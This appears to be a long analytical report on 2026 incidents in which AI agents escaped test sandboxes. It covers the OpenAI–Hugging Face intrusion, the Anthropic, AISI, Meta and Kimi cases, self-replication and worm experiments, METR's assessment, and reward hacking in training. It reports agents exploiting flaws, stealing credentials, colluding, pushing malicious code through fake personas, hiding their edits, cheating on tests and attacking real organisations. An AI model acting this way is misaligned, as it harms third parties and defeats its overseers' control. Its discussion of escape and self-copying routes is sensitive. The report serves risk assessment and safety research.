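The bigger limits come from the scope that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on. The period under review ended on July 13, so nobody from METR or Redwood examined the events of July 19. The investigators saw only one transcript from before Artifactory was rebuilt. The agreement also left out how far the break-ins reached, how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves because OpenAI had deactivated it.

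OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' text. They say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They stand by their findings, but admit that their wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

The public therefore relies on OpenAI's account of July 19. The company had outside help, including from the security firm CrowdStrike, which it brought in to validate key findings. But CrowdStrike was working on OpenAI's response and has not published a separate account like those from METR and Redwood.

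### How well does the case fit the claim?

A known flaw was the exception among the weaknesses that the agents used:

| Date | What the agents gained | What they used |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Internet access | A flaw in Artifactory; OpenAI doesn't say whether it was already public |
| June 26 | Administrator control of Artifactory | An unknown flaw |
| July 8–9 | Internet access again | An unknown flaw |
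| July 10 | Access to Hugging Face accounts | Login tokens exposed online |
| July 11 | Control of Hugging Face servers | Unknown flaws |
| July 13 | Artifactory's signing key | An unknown flaw |
| July 19 | Root on an OpenAI machine | A published Linux flaw |
| July 19 | Administrator rights again | A key that earlier agents had left behind |

If OpenAI had fixed the Linux flaw in time, the agents would still have reached the internet and Hugging Face. They might also have obtained most of what they did on July 19, because they had read the 956 secrets more than an hour before they used the flaw to gain root, and the leftover key gave them another route to administrator rights.

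A supporter of the claim could reply that the Linux step is more worrying because it takes less skill. Only a very capable model can find several unknown flaws in a week and chain them together, but many more models could read a version number, look up a public notice and adapt somebody else's exploit. This seems right, and it means that the claim could apply to weaker models than the ones at OpenAI. In this case, though, the models exploited the known flaw only after the intrusion was well under way.

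The May flaw might also count as partly known, because an OpenAI team had seen agents on the internet that month. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the team had identified the mistake that let them out.

The agents' access was partly monitored. OpenAI's security tools raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19, and its staff investigated each time. But chain-of-thought monitoring did not run on these tests, and no other check stopped the agents in time, so most of the incident counts as unmonitored access. The agents had internet access for more than eleven days in July before anyone stopped the tests.

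The agents were working inside tests that OpenAI had started, on computers it had assigned to them, and the company had records of what they wrote, so this is still some way from the usual picture of a model that escapes monitoring. The agents crashed a service that other work depended on and left thousands of messages in it. They could do so much because the people who saw the signs did not connect them quickly enough.

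### Did any agent copy a model?

Neither report describes agents copying any model's weights or starting an unsanctioned copy of a model. Neither explicitly denies it, either.

Hugging Face's phrase "self-migrating command-and-control" could be misread as describing a model that moves from machine to machine. Command-and-control is the channel through which an attacker sends instructions to machines it has taken over. In OpenAI's account, a small script on the Hugging Face workers fetched and ran those instructions, and the agents that wrote them were still part of OpenAI's tests. Agents also started groups of programs on OpenAI's cluster, and responders shut down six of these groups on July 20. OpenAI gives no indication that any of the programs was a language model.

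Some evidence suggests that no copying took place. When a large share of the agents stopped on July 12, the attack lost its coordinators and wound down. If those agents had set up copies elsewhere, the copies would presumably have carried on. The agents also may not have been able to read the weights, even with full control of the cluster they took over. A sandbox carries out a model's actions, but the model itself can run on different machines, and OpenAI describes that cluster as one that supported virtual machines.

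But the record has gaps after July 13, when the agents had the signing key and were at their most powerful. The outside investigation ends there, and OpenAI's list of events has no entries for the next six days. Wijk and colleagues mention that a later group of agents rediscovered the board after July 13 and sent many more signed messages, but did not study those messages. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the 956 secrets could have given access to model weights. The agents most likely did not copy any weights, since a company that disclosed this much would have had a hard time leaving that out. This assumes, however, that OpenAI looked in the right places.

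OpenAI's clean-up shows that it can be hard to find every running version of a model. By July 23 the company believed it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and secured the weights. Six days later, on July 29, it found and stopped another version, which had been getting little traffic. Nothing suggests that agents had started it, and a researcher's forgotten project is a much more ordinary explanation.

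The agents found other ways to keep their work going after a run ended, none of which required copying weights. The agent that founded the July message board was running low on budget when a new agent arrived with the same task and much more budget left. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the new agent took over and directed hundreds of others. Some agents left behind small programs that reported to the board after the agents had finished. On July 19, the leftover key let agents running on a different model continue from where the earlier ones had stopped.

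## Have other models broken out of their test environments?

Yes, but in nearly every other case the agents used an internet connection that was already open. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, 2026, Anthropic went through its old test records and found intrusions of its own. By August 7 there were similar reports about models from Meta and Moonshot, and about tests at AISI. These are the nine best-documented cases besides the Hugging Face attack:

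| Agents | Task | How they reached the internet | What they reached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude models, in four cases | Break into a practice network built by Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | Live systems of outside organisations | Anthropic searched old transcripts |
| An OpenAI model | Break into a practice network built by Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | A real website | Irregular told OpenAI |
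| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Security test with Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | A company's internal systems | Press reports |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Break into AISI's practice networks | Connection switched on deliberately | A real software project, its maintainers and several online services | AISI's security team saw unusual traffic |
| Kimi K3 | Test of defensive skills at Frontier Security, an American firm | Connection left open by mistake | Public files only | Frontier Security reported it |
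| OpenAI agents | Undergoing tests | Escaped a secured environment | A German wiki | OpenAI disclosed it weeks later |

ABC News described Anthropic's models as having "escaped" in *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), as it had OpenAI's, but Anthropic's agents didn't have to break anything to get out. AISI had allowed its agents onto the internet, so they did not escape.

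### One faulty set-up, three companies

Irregular, which tests models for several AI companies, built the environments in six of the nine cases. Anthropic and OpenAI both set their agents capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a mistake in the set-up.

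The models ran without the filters that block attacks in the public versions. Anthropic's models still had their safety training, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began its search on July 23, stopped all its security tests that day, and had found three cases among 141,006 runs by the next day.

In one of them, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but continued. In another case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised the company was unconnected to the exercise.

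Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published a malicious package for its practice target to install on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's live database. It had also looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account.

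The intrusions used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Even so, the two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed them.

Anthropic's first search also missed a case. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This was the earliest of these intrusions, about four months before the trouble at OpenAI began. Anthropic explained in a longer assessment on September 9 that it had found the case only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. After finding it, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

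OpenAI's case at Irregular sounds much like the Opus 4.7 case and may have involved the same exercise. The model attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target. It used what OpenAI (2026) called a "basic security vulnerability", then found and used credentials for the site. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident on July 29, two days after Anthropic told Irregular about the Claude cases.

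Meta's case came out through the press. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 got into a company's systems and made changes there. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). According to The News, Irregular said it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

These six cases all resulted from the same sort of mistake by the same supplier, so they are weaker evidence of an industry-wide problem than they first appear.

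### Open internet access at AISI

Between July 25 and 28, AISI had seven models make 122 attempts to attack two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters. Both were usual in its security tests at the time. AISI confirms that in 10 of these attempts an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, most of which were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

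That agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to argue for accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI admits that several of the attempts it describes failed only because people were vigilant.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of July 28, when its general monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days, because the test itself had no monitoring.

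Some of the agents also helped each other, as OpenAI's had on their message board. One left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate, and later agents reused accounts and files it had left there. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol also used a GitHub login token that another company's agent had left in public.

According to AISI's August account, no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. However, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined eight other runs and, in six, found Mythos 5 repeatedly guessing the evaluation computer's password. This looks like an attempt to gain privileges on the tester's machine, but there is no confirmation that it succeeded.

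### Kimi K3 and OpenAI's other escapes

Kimi K3 did the least damage and didn't break into anything. Frontier Security was testing the model's defensive skills in a sandbox whose outgoing connection was open. Kimi found the connection, downloaded the test's answer key from GitHub and read the solution, according to The Next Web (2026). Nobody seems to have needed to switch off safeguards, since Frontier's founder told Insurance Journal (2026) that the public version of Kimi has no such guardrails.

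Frontier and AISI disagree about whose mistake this was. Frontier had built the sandbox with Inspect, free testing software from AISI. According to *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026), AISI called Frontier's account inaccurate and said that users have to configure the software for their own needs. Frontier replied that it had used the default settings. If Frontier is right, other testers who kept the defaults may have the same gap in their sandboxes without knowing it.

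OpenAI's remaining cases may be more relevant to the claim because they seem to have started inside its own test environments. Aaj TV's *OpenAI uncovers more AI agent breakouts as hacking probe widens* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the company's investigation who said the company had found more escapes. TechRadar describes one from shortly after the Hugging Face attack, in which agents took over an obscure German wiki and used it as a message board. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that outside researchers have since said OpenAI's agents used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed.

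### Were these just configuration errors?

People arguably caused most of this. They told capable models to attack something, removed the filters and left the internet connected. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions involved. The Next Web similarly blames the evaluation supply chain. In July Anthropic mostly agreed, describing its cases as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as intended.

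Mythos 5 had kept writing in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. By September, Anthropic had decided that it had been too quick to accept this as what the model believed, and it ran several experiments to check.

In one experiment, researchers showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had seen during the PyPI case, one output at a time. The fresh instances judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence, but mostly didn't while working on the task.

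In another experiment, the researchers replayed the run from shortly before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays with these signs, up from about 11% without them. Its actions hardly changed, and it went outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. It gave up its original route to PyPI only when a message stated outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet.

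Anthropic had also suggested in July that clearer instructions would probably have kept Claude off the internet. When researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the named targets, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% if it had taken three more turns since. The replays started partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so they don't show what effect a clear rule at the outset would have had. But an operator would be unwise to rely on a line in the instructions in a run longer than ten hours.

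AISI's researchers reached a similar view using their own simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It found similar but weaker results in other companies' models.

The original AISI runs also allow a rough comparison between models, because all seven worked on the same two networks. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These differences suggest that the open connection isn't the whole explanation, though weaker models may not have got far enough to try anything. Some runs also had faulty instructions that ruled out the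 intended solution, but AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

Newer models have behaved better in tests. In Anthropic's simulated version of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suggests that better training may be the reason. AISI also saw an improvement but, according to XenoSpectrum, can't rule out that the newer models behaved cautiously because they recognised the test.

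The configuration errors explain how most of the agents got online, but not why some kept attacking after that. AISI (2026) now says that alignment failures contributed to its incident and that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

The sceptic's argument is also weak because a configuration error is itself a kind of vulnerability. The operator is no safer if an agent gets out through a misconfigured network than if it gets out through a bug in the code. AI companies run enormous numbers of agents on complicated systems, often with outside suppliers, and they will make more mistakes like Irregular's.

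This reply has two limits, though. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, so it wasn't a known flaw in the claim's sense. And an agent that uses an open connection has not shown that it could escape an environment where the connection is closed. The evidence for that kind of escape comes from OpenAI.

### How many of the cases fit the claim?

Including the Hugging Face attack, there are ten cases. Only the Hugging Face attack clearly involved a known flaw in the operator's own software, a published Linux flaw that agents used on July 19. The German wiki case could be a second, depending on how the agents got out. At AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol prepared an attack on a known vulnerability, but the vulnerability was in the practice network that AISI had told it to break into, and the attack didn't work.

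None of the ten cases is known to have involved an unsanctioned copy of a model. Anthropic says Claude did not exfiltrate itself in the three cases it first reported. Anthropic ran its tests on separate computers with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so an agent that reached the internet from there was not obviously closer to its own weights.

The cases are much better evidence for premise 3, that models get access nobody monitors. Each of Anthropic's runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with an open connection that neither the company nor its supplier had noticed. There are probably more such cases. Anthropic missed one of its own even after reviewing more than 140,000 runs, and a developer that has never searched its records would be unlikely to know if it had any.

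## Could a model run copies of itself without permission?

Nobody has reported finding an unsanctioned copy of a model in any of the ten intrusions, so the evidence on premise 4 comes from laboratory experiments and from METR's study of four AI companies. This evidence suggests that a model with the right access could probably start a few extra agents inside its operator's systems, but would have much more trouble setting itself up elsewhere or surviving once people started looking for it.

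### What a running copy needs

To run a copy of itself, a model needs either its weights or access to a service that has already loaded them. As *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out, a language model normally can't read its own weights. An agent that can open the file containing them could copy it and start a new instance. But an agent may not need the file, because AI companies run services that keep a model loaded and answer requests from many users and agents at once. An agent that can send requests to such a service can use it to run other agents.

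If there is no such service, the copy needs suitable chips with enough memory to hold the weights. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It runs on one data-centre chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. A larger Qwen model with 122 billion parameters has about 119 gigabytes (GB) of weights and runs on two faster chips, for $5 to $8 an hour.

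The copy also needs network access, to start and to do anything useful afterwards, and credentials that the other systems accept, such as a password or key. Software flaws matter most to the claim here, because an agent without credentials may be able to exploit a flaw to get in anyway, or to steal or create the credentials it lacks, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Finally, the model needs time before somebody discovers it. In the Qwen experiments described below, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the typical company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 figure the researchers cite from the security firm Mandiant. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff also didn't notice for weeks that agents were colluding to cheat on tests. Tom's Hardware attributes part of OpenAI's delay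 in tracing the Hugging Face attack to testing several advanced models at once, which produces so much monitoring data that one misbehaving agent is hard to pick out.

### Three places to run

How hard these needs are to meet depends on where the unsanctioned agents run:

| | On the operator's existing model service | As a new copy in the operator's data centre | As a new copy somewhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
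| Weights | Already loaded | Access to the file, or permission to start another instance | The whole file, sent out of the data centre |
| Chips | Shared with other users of the service | Unused or diverted chips | Rented or hijacked machines |
| Network access | A connection to the service | A connection to internal storage and machines | A way out, and a way into the new machines |
| Credentials | An account or key for the service | Rights to use the storage and chips | The same rights, plus access to the new machines |
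| Likely signs | Unexplained requests and costs | Unfamiliar jobs and missing capacity | A large outbound transfer |
| Who can stop it | The operator | The operator | Whoever controls the new machines |

The easiest way for a model to run extra agents is to use the existing service. This doesn't strictly create a copy, because the weights aren't loaded a second time. But if no human knows about the extra agents, they are a rogue deployment by METR's definition, and ten agents on a shared service can do much the same work as ten on a private one. So it seems reasonable to count this case towards premise 4, although this makes the premise much easier to satisfy. It is also the easiest case for the operator to shut down, because every request passes through a service the operator controls.

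A new copy in the data centre doesn't depend on that service, so it could keep running after the operator revoked the agent's account there. It would occupy chips that somebody else may want, but at a company where hundreds of researchers start jobs every day, one more job might not attract attention for a while.

A copy running outside the data centre needs everything listed in the table. Limits on outbound data and required approvals for access to weights can prevent such a copy from being made. OpenAI says it has been "further controlling access to model weights" since the July incident.

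### Qwen's copies on three continents

The most direct test of copying to other machines is in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 paper from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Palisade's agents had to break into the target machine first, whereas earlier experiments gave the agent access from the start. In one of those earlier experiments, from 2025, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters copied itself 70% of the time.

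The researchers put an agent on a machine that held a model's weights. They told it to break into a second machine, which ran a website with a single easy flaw, and to install the model there along with the software that lets it act as an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task:

| Agent's model | Release | Weights it had to install | Successful runs |
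|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Qwen's | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

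Some models often refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and the larger Qwen model in 77 of 124, though the researchers could get around Qwen's refusals by describing the task differently.

Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and got the model working in 2. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs, so it was no better at breaking in, but it was far better at the ordinary technical work of moving a large file and getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine. General progress in software engineering can therefore make self-copying easier even if nobody trains a model for it.

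In a separate demonstration, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started one Qwen3.6-27B agent on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, installed a working copy of itself there and passed on its instructions. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth, each time through a different kind of flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers ended the experiment there, although the last copy could have continued.

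A single chain doesn't show how often this would work. In similar tests with the larger Qwen model, where each new copy attacked the next target, success rates were 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. Multiplying these by the 19% rate for the first step gives roughly one complete chain per thousand tries. A real attack would probably succeed more often, because a copy could try again after failing, and Qwen3.6-27B did better than the larger model at the first step.

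In other respects the test was easier than reality. The targets had no defences, and their websites stored login details for the whole machine, which real websites rarely do. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack and made sure it had chips able to run the model, which few machines on the open internet have. The Palisade paper says that finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to a model copying itself outside a test, but the researchers didn't test whether the agent could do this.

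### A worm on 33 machines

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Past worms carried a fixed set of exploits, so defenders could stop them by patching a few flaws. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine. They released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, each with at least one planted flaw, and left it alone for seven days. They repeated this 15 times.

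On average, the worm gained administrator rights on 23 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or about 62% of the network. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded, but there were soon many copies, and they kept retrying machines where earlier attempts had failed. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, which is slow for a worm.

However, none of these copies ran its own model. The worm consists of a program that carries out attacks and a model that the program queries for its next step. In the main runs, every copy of the program queried models that the researchers ran on a shared pool of chips. These runs therefore show that an agent program can spread while relying on a model hosted elsewhere. The researchers separately tested the complete set-up on machines with their own chips, and the worm got both the program and the model running in 22 of 32 attempts.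 They had given the worm special tools for copying itself because the model made too many mistakes without them.

Three additional machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. When the worm could look up public information about these flaws, it gained administrator rights in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). The model was an ordinary one from 2025, small enough to run on a single chip, which supports the idea that a published flaw can be dangerous even if the model is not especially capable.

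The network had no antivirus software or active firewall, and every machine could contact every other. Guan and colleagues also chose not to give the worm ways to hide. The experiment shows how far such a worm can spread when nobody tries to stop it, but provides little evidence of how it would do against defenders.

### Extra instances in Shanghai

The tests at Shanghai AI Laboratory are the closest of the three to the claim's setting because no agent had to break into anything. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) placed agents inside a cluster where the agents already had permission to start more instances of their own service. The agents had to keep the service available while an automated process kept shutting instances down to save resources.

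Of the 21 model variants, 18 started at least one new instance in some of their runs, and 14 did so in more than half. But adding instances to the shrinking group was only a temporary fix. A lasting one required a separate deployment that the automated process would not affect, and only 7 variants ever created one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70% of its runs. Nearly all the models were at least six months old when the report appeared in February, so current ones would probably do better.

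Several models also started more instances than they needed. Claude Sonnet 4 started more than three in 90% of its runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 80%. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the agents had to handle changing demand, larger models were more prone to adding copies than smaller ones in the same family. Some highly capable models, however, stayed within their limits.

Liu and colleagues describe the separate deployment as an "escape" from an existential threat, which seems overstated. The agents had orders to keep a service running and permission to manage it, and a human engineer with the same orders might have done the same thing.

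It is also unclear how many of the new instances contained a model. The laboratory doesn't have the weights of Claude or GPT-4o, so extra instances of those agents must have sent their requests to the companies' own services. For these models at least, the experiment tested whether agents could start more instances of themselves on an existing service, and it doesn't show that they could copy their own weights. It does suggest that an unsanctioned deployment could begin innocently, with an agent that has broad permissions and is told to keep something running.

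### Why this doesn't show that a frontier model could move itself

The Qwen agents started with their own weights on the machine they were working from. The weights are also public, and in some successful runs agents downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of transferring them. Opus 4.6 did this most often.

Opus 4.6 could not have done the same with its own weights, which Anthropic doesn't publish. The Claude and GPT agents in the study reached their models over the internet and couldn't copy them, so the researchers asked them to install Qwen instead. The 81% measures how well Opus 4.6 can install another developer's small model.

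An agent inside an AI company may be in a similar position, because its sandbox and its model can run on different machines. It would first have to reach the system that stores the weights, which the operator presumably protects better than a test website. It would then face the problem that the Qwen agents started with.

Size is another barrier. The leading American companies don't publish the size of their models, but Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters. If each parameter takes about as much space as in the 122-billion-parameter Qwen, the weights come to roughly 1,000 GB. Holding them in memory would take at least 13 of the 80 GB chips that Palisade used. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than two hours, compared with about 16 minutes for that Qwen model. Neither requirement is impossible for an attacker to meet, but few strangers'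 computers have 13 such chips working together, and their owners would probably notice someone else using them.

In principle, a model could recreate itself without copying any weights, by writing the code and training material for a successor. *Self-Replicating Language Models* explores this idea mostly with models of 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, all more than 20,000 times smaller than Qwen3.6-27B. A frontier model that tried this would need something like another full training run, and it is hard to see how a company could overlook that.

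The Palisade paper mentions that, instead of copying itself in full, a rogue frontier agent could train a smaller model to imitate it or use a different model altogether. An agent that installed Qwen on a few stolen machines would have helpers that its operator couldn't switch off. They would be much less capable than the agent, but the worm experiment suggests that they could still do damage.

The argument that secret weights prevent copying is also weaker for open-weight models. Anyone, including an agent running on Kimi K3, can download that model's weights, so the remaining obstacle is finding enough chips. For closed models, these experiments most closely resemble conditions inside the operator's own data centre, which already has the weights and chips, but outsiders can't easily test what happens there.

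### METR's look inside four companies

METR had some inside access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then the public one. It assessed whole companies instead of single models so that it could repeat the assessments periodically, without waiting for a product launch.

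METR assessed the agents' means (what harmful actions they were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could get past the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting small deployments without permission, but "did not have the means to make them highly robust". This conclusion is about what could have happened, and doesn't mean that any agent started one.

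METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish projects that would take human experts days or weeks when the results were easy to check, as in finding software flaws. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. Starting a small unauthorised deployment is mostly an engineering problem, but keeping it hidden depends on the skills at which they were weaker. METR also found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

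The report has several limits, most of which METR describes itself. Any company could withdraw until it had approved the use of its information, so one could have dropped out over bad results without the public knowing. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details. METR disclosed these changes only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says a number of interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

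METR stands by its conclusions but admits that its need for good relations with the companies it studies affected its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that was not particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week early, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

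Most of these pressures would tend to make the companies look safer than they were, so the worrying part of the finding, that small rogue deployments were plausible, is easier to trust than the reassuring part. A sceptic might answer that METR exists to study such dangers and may be inclined to find them, and "plausible" is admittedly a weak claim.

The finding is also getting old. The period METR studied ended before the trouble at OpenAI began and well before the release of Astra. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months". It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but had not published one by early December.

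METR's recent work has been narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed one company's account of its own risks. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but that review covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

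Some evidence supports the forecast of growing capability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. This doesn't show whether rogue deployments have become more robust, because the companies may also have improved their defences. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident limit on loss-of-control risk even a few months ahead.

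### Starting a copy and keeping it running

METR thinks agents in early 2026 could not have hidden a rogue deployment "of significant scale" from an active investigation, or kept one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. So premise 4 was plausibly true then if a few unnoticed agents are enough, but probably false if the copies had to survive a determined search.

Both of METR's conditions depend on the company already suspecting something. A company doesn't investigate a deployment it has no reason to think exists, and a small deployment could do a lot of work undetected. A larger deployment could do more, but it would use more chips and leave more traces, making an investigation more likely.

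OpenAI's July incident fits this pattern, although the agents were still part of sanctioned tests. They survived the clean-up in early July, when engineers were mainly dealing with an outage, but did not survive the response that began on July 19, after staff had recognised the problem. There is little evidence that they could have resisted a proper search.

Finding every copy could still be difficult. Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes changed its own code after a failed attack, so the researchers couldn't rely on its activity logs and checked each machine independently. A company investigating a rogue deployment would need to do the same on any machine where the agents had administrator rights. If it missed a copy, that copy might reinfect machines the company had already cleaned. The worm's design allows for this, but the researchers didn't test it against defenders trying to remove it,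 so how long it would survive such efforts is unknown.

A copy outside the data centre would be harder to shut down, but its activity would no longer blend in with the operator's normal activity. The owner of the chips it runs on may notice a higher electricity bill, a slow machine or a customer's failed payment.

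## Why would a model do this?

In the public incidents so far, the models mostly seem to have broken rules to score well on a task. There is much less evidence that any of them wanted to keep running for its own sake. Premise 5, that a model with the chance would start unsanctioned copies, could be true with either motive, but the motive affects when an operator should expect such copies and how long they would last.

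### Three possible motives

The simplest explanation is that the model is trying to finish its assigned task by forbidden means. If so, misconduct should be most common when the permitted means don't work, and better tasks and clearer instructions should reduce it a lot. The model would start a copy of itself only if that helped with the task, and would have no reason to keep the copy running afterwards.

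A model might instead exploit flaws to get more computing power or time for its task. Extra resources help with almost any long job, so this could happen even when the task is possible without them. The operator would see agents taking over machines, extending their compute or time limits, or starting helper agents.

A model might exploit software flaws because it has lasting aims of its own, such as staying in operation or escaping human control. It would pursue these aims across unrelated tasks and after each task ended. It would also have a reason to hide them from people and to behave well when it thought it was being watched. Lasting aims are hard to rule out because a model that hid them well would look like one that had none.

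### What OpenAI's training rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a scoring program rewards the successful attempts, which makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in those attempts. If the model succeeds by cheating and the program doesn't detect it, training makes the model more likely to cheat again.

OpenAI found that this had happened to the models behind the Hugging Face attack. In one training task, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original, although it could send test inputs to a hidden copy. It exploited a flaw in the set-up to reach that copy, submitted it as its own work and received the reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights and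 used them to change the timestamp.

OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating had increased over the training runs. In one run that contributed to the research model, out-of-bounds probing of the computing environment also increased. Unauthorised messaging between agents stayed about as common, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks agents picked up the messaging habit from legitimate training in which they worked together through an official tool. The research model was also in training while the first message board and the route to the internet were available, so it may have learned that such things were worth looking for.

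OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the company has checked it. A rise in cheating during training doesn't prove that the rewards caused it, because a model that is becoming more capable will find more ways to cheat anyway. OpenAI is blaming its own training, which makes the explanation somewhat easier to believe, though the company might still prefer it to the idea that its model had aims of its own.

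### Impossible tasks and long runs

The best evidence for the task-driven explanation is that agents looked for help mainly on tasks that no model had solved in OpenAI's testing. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the ExploitGym benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

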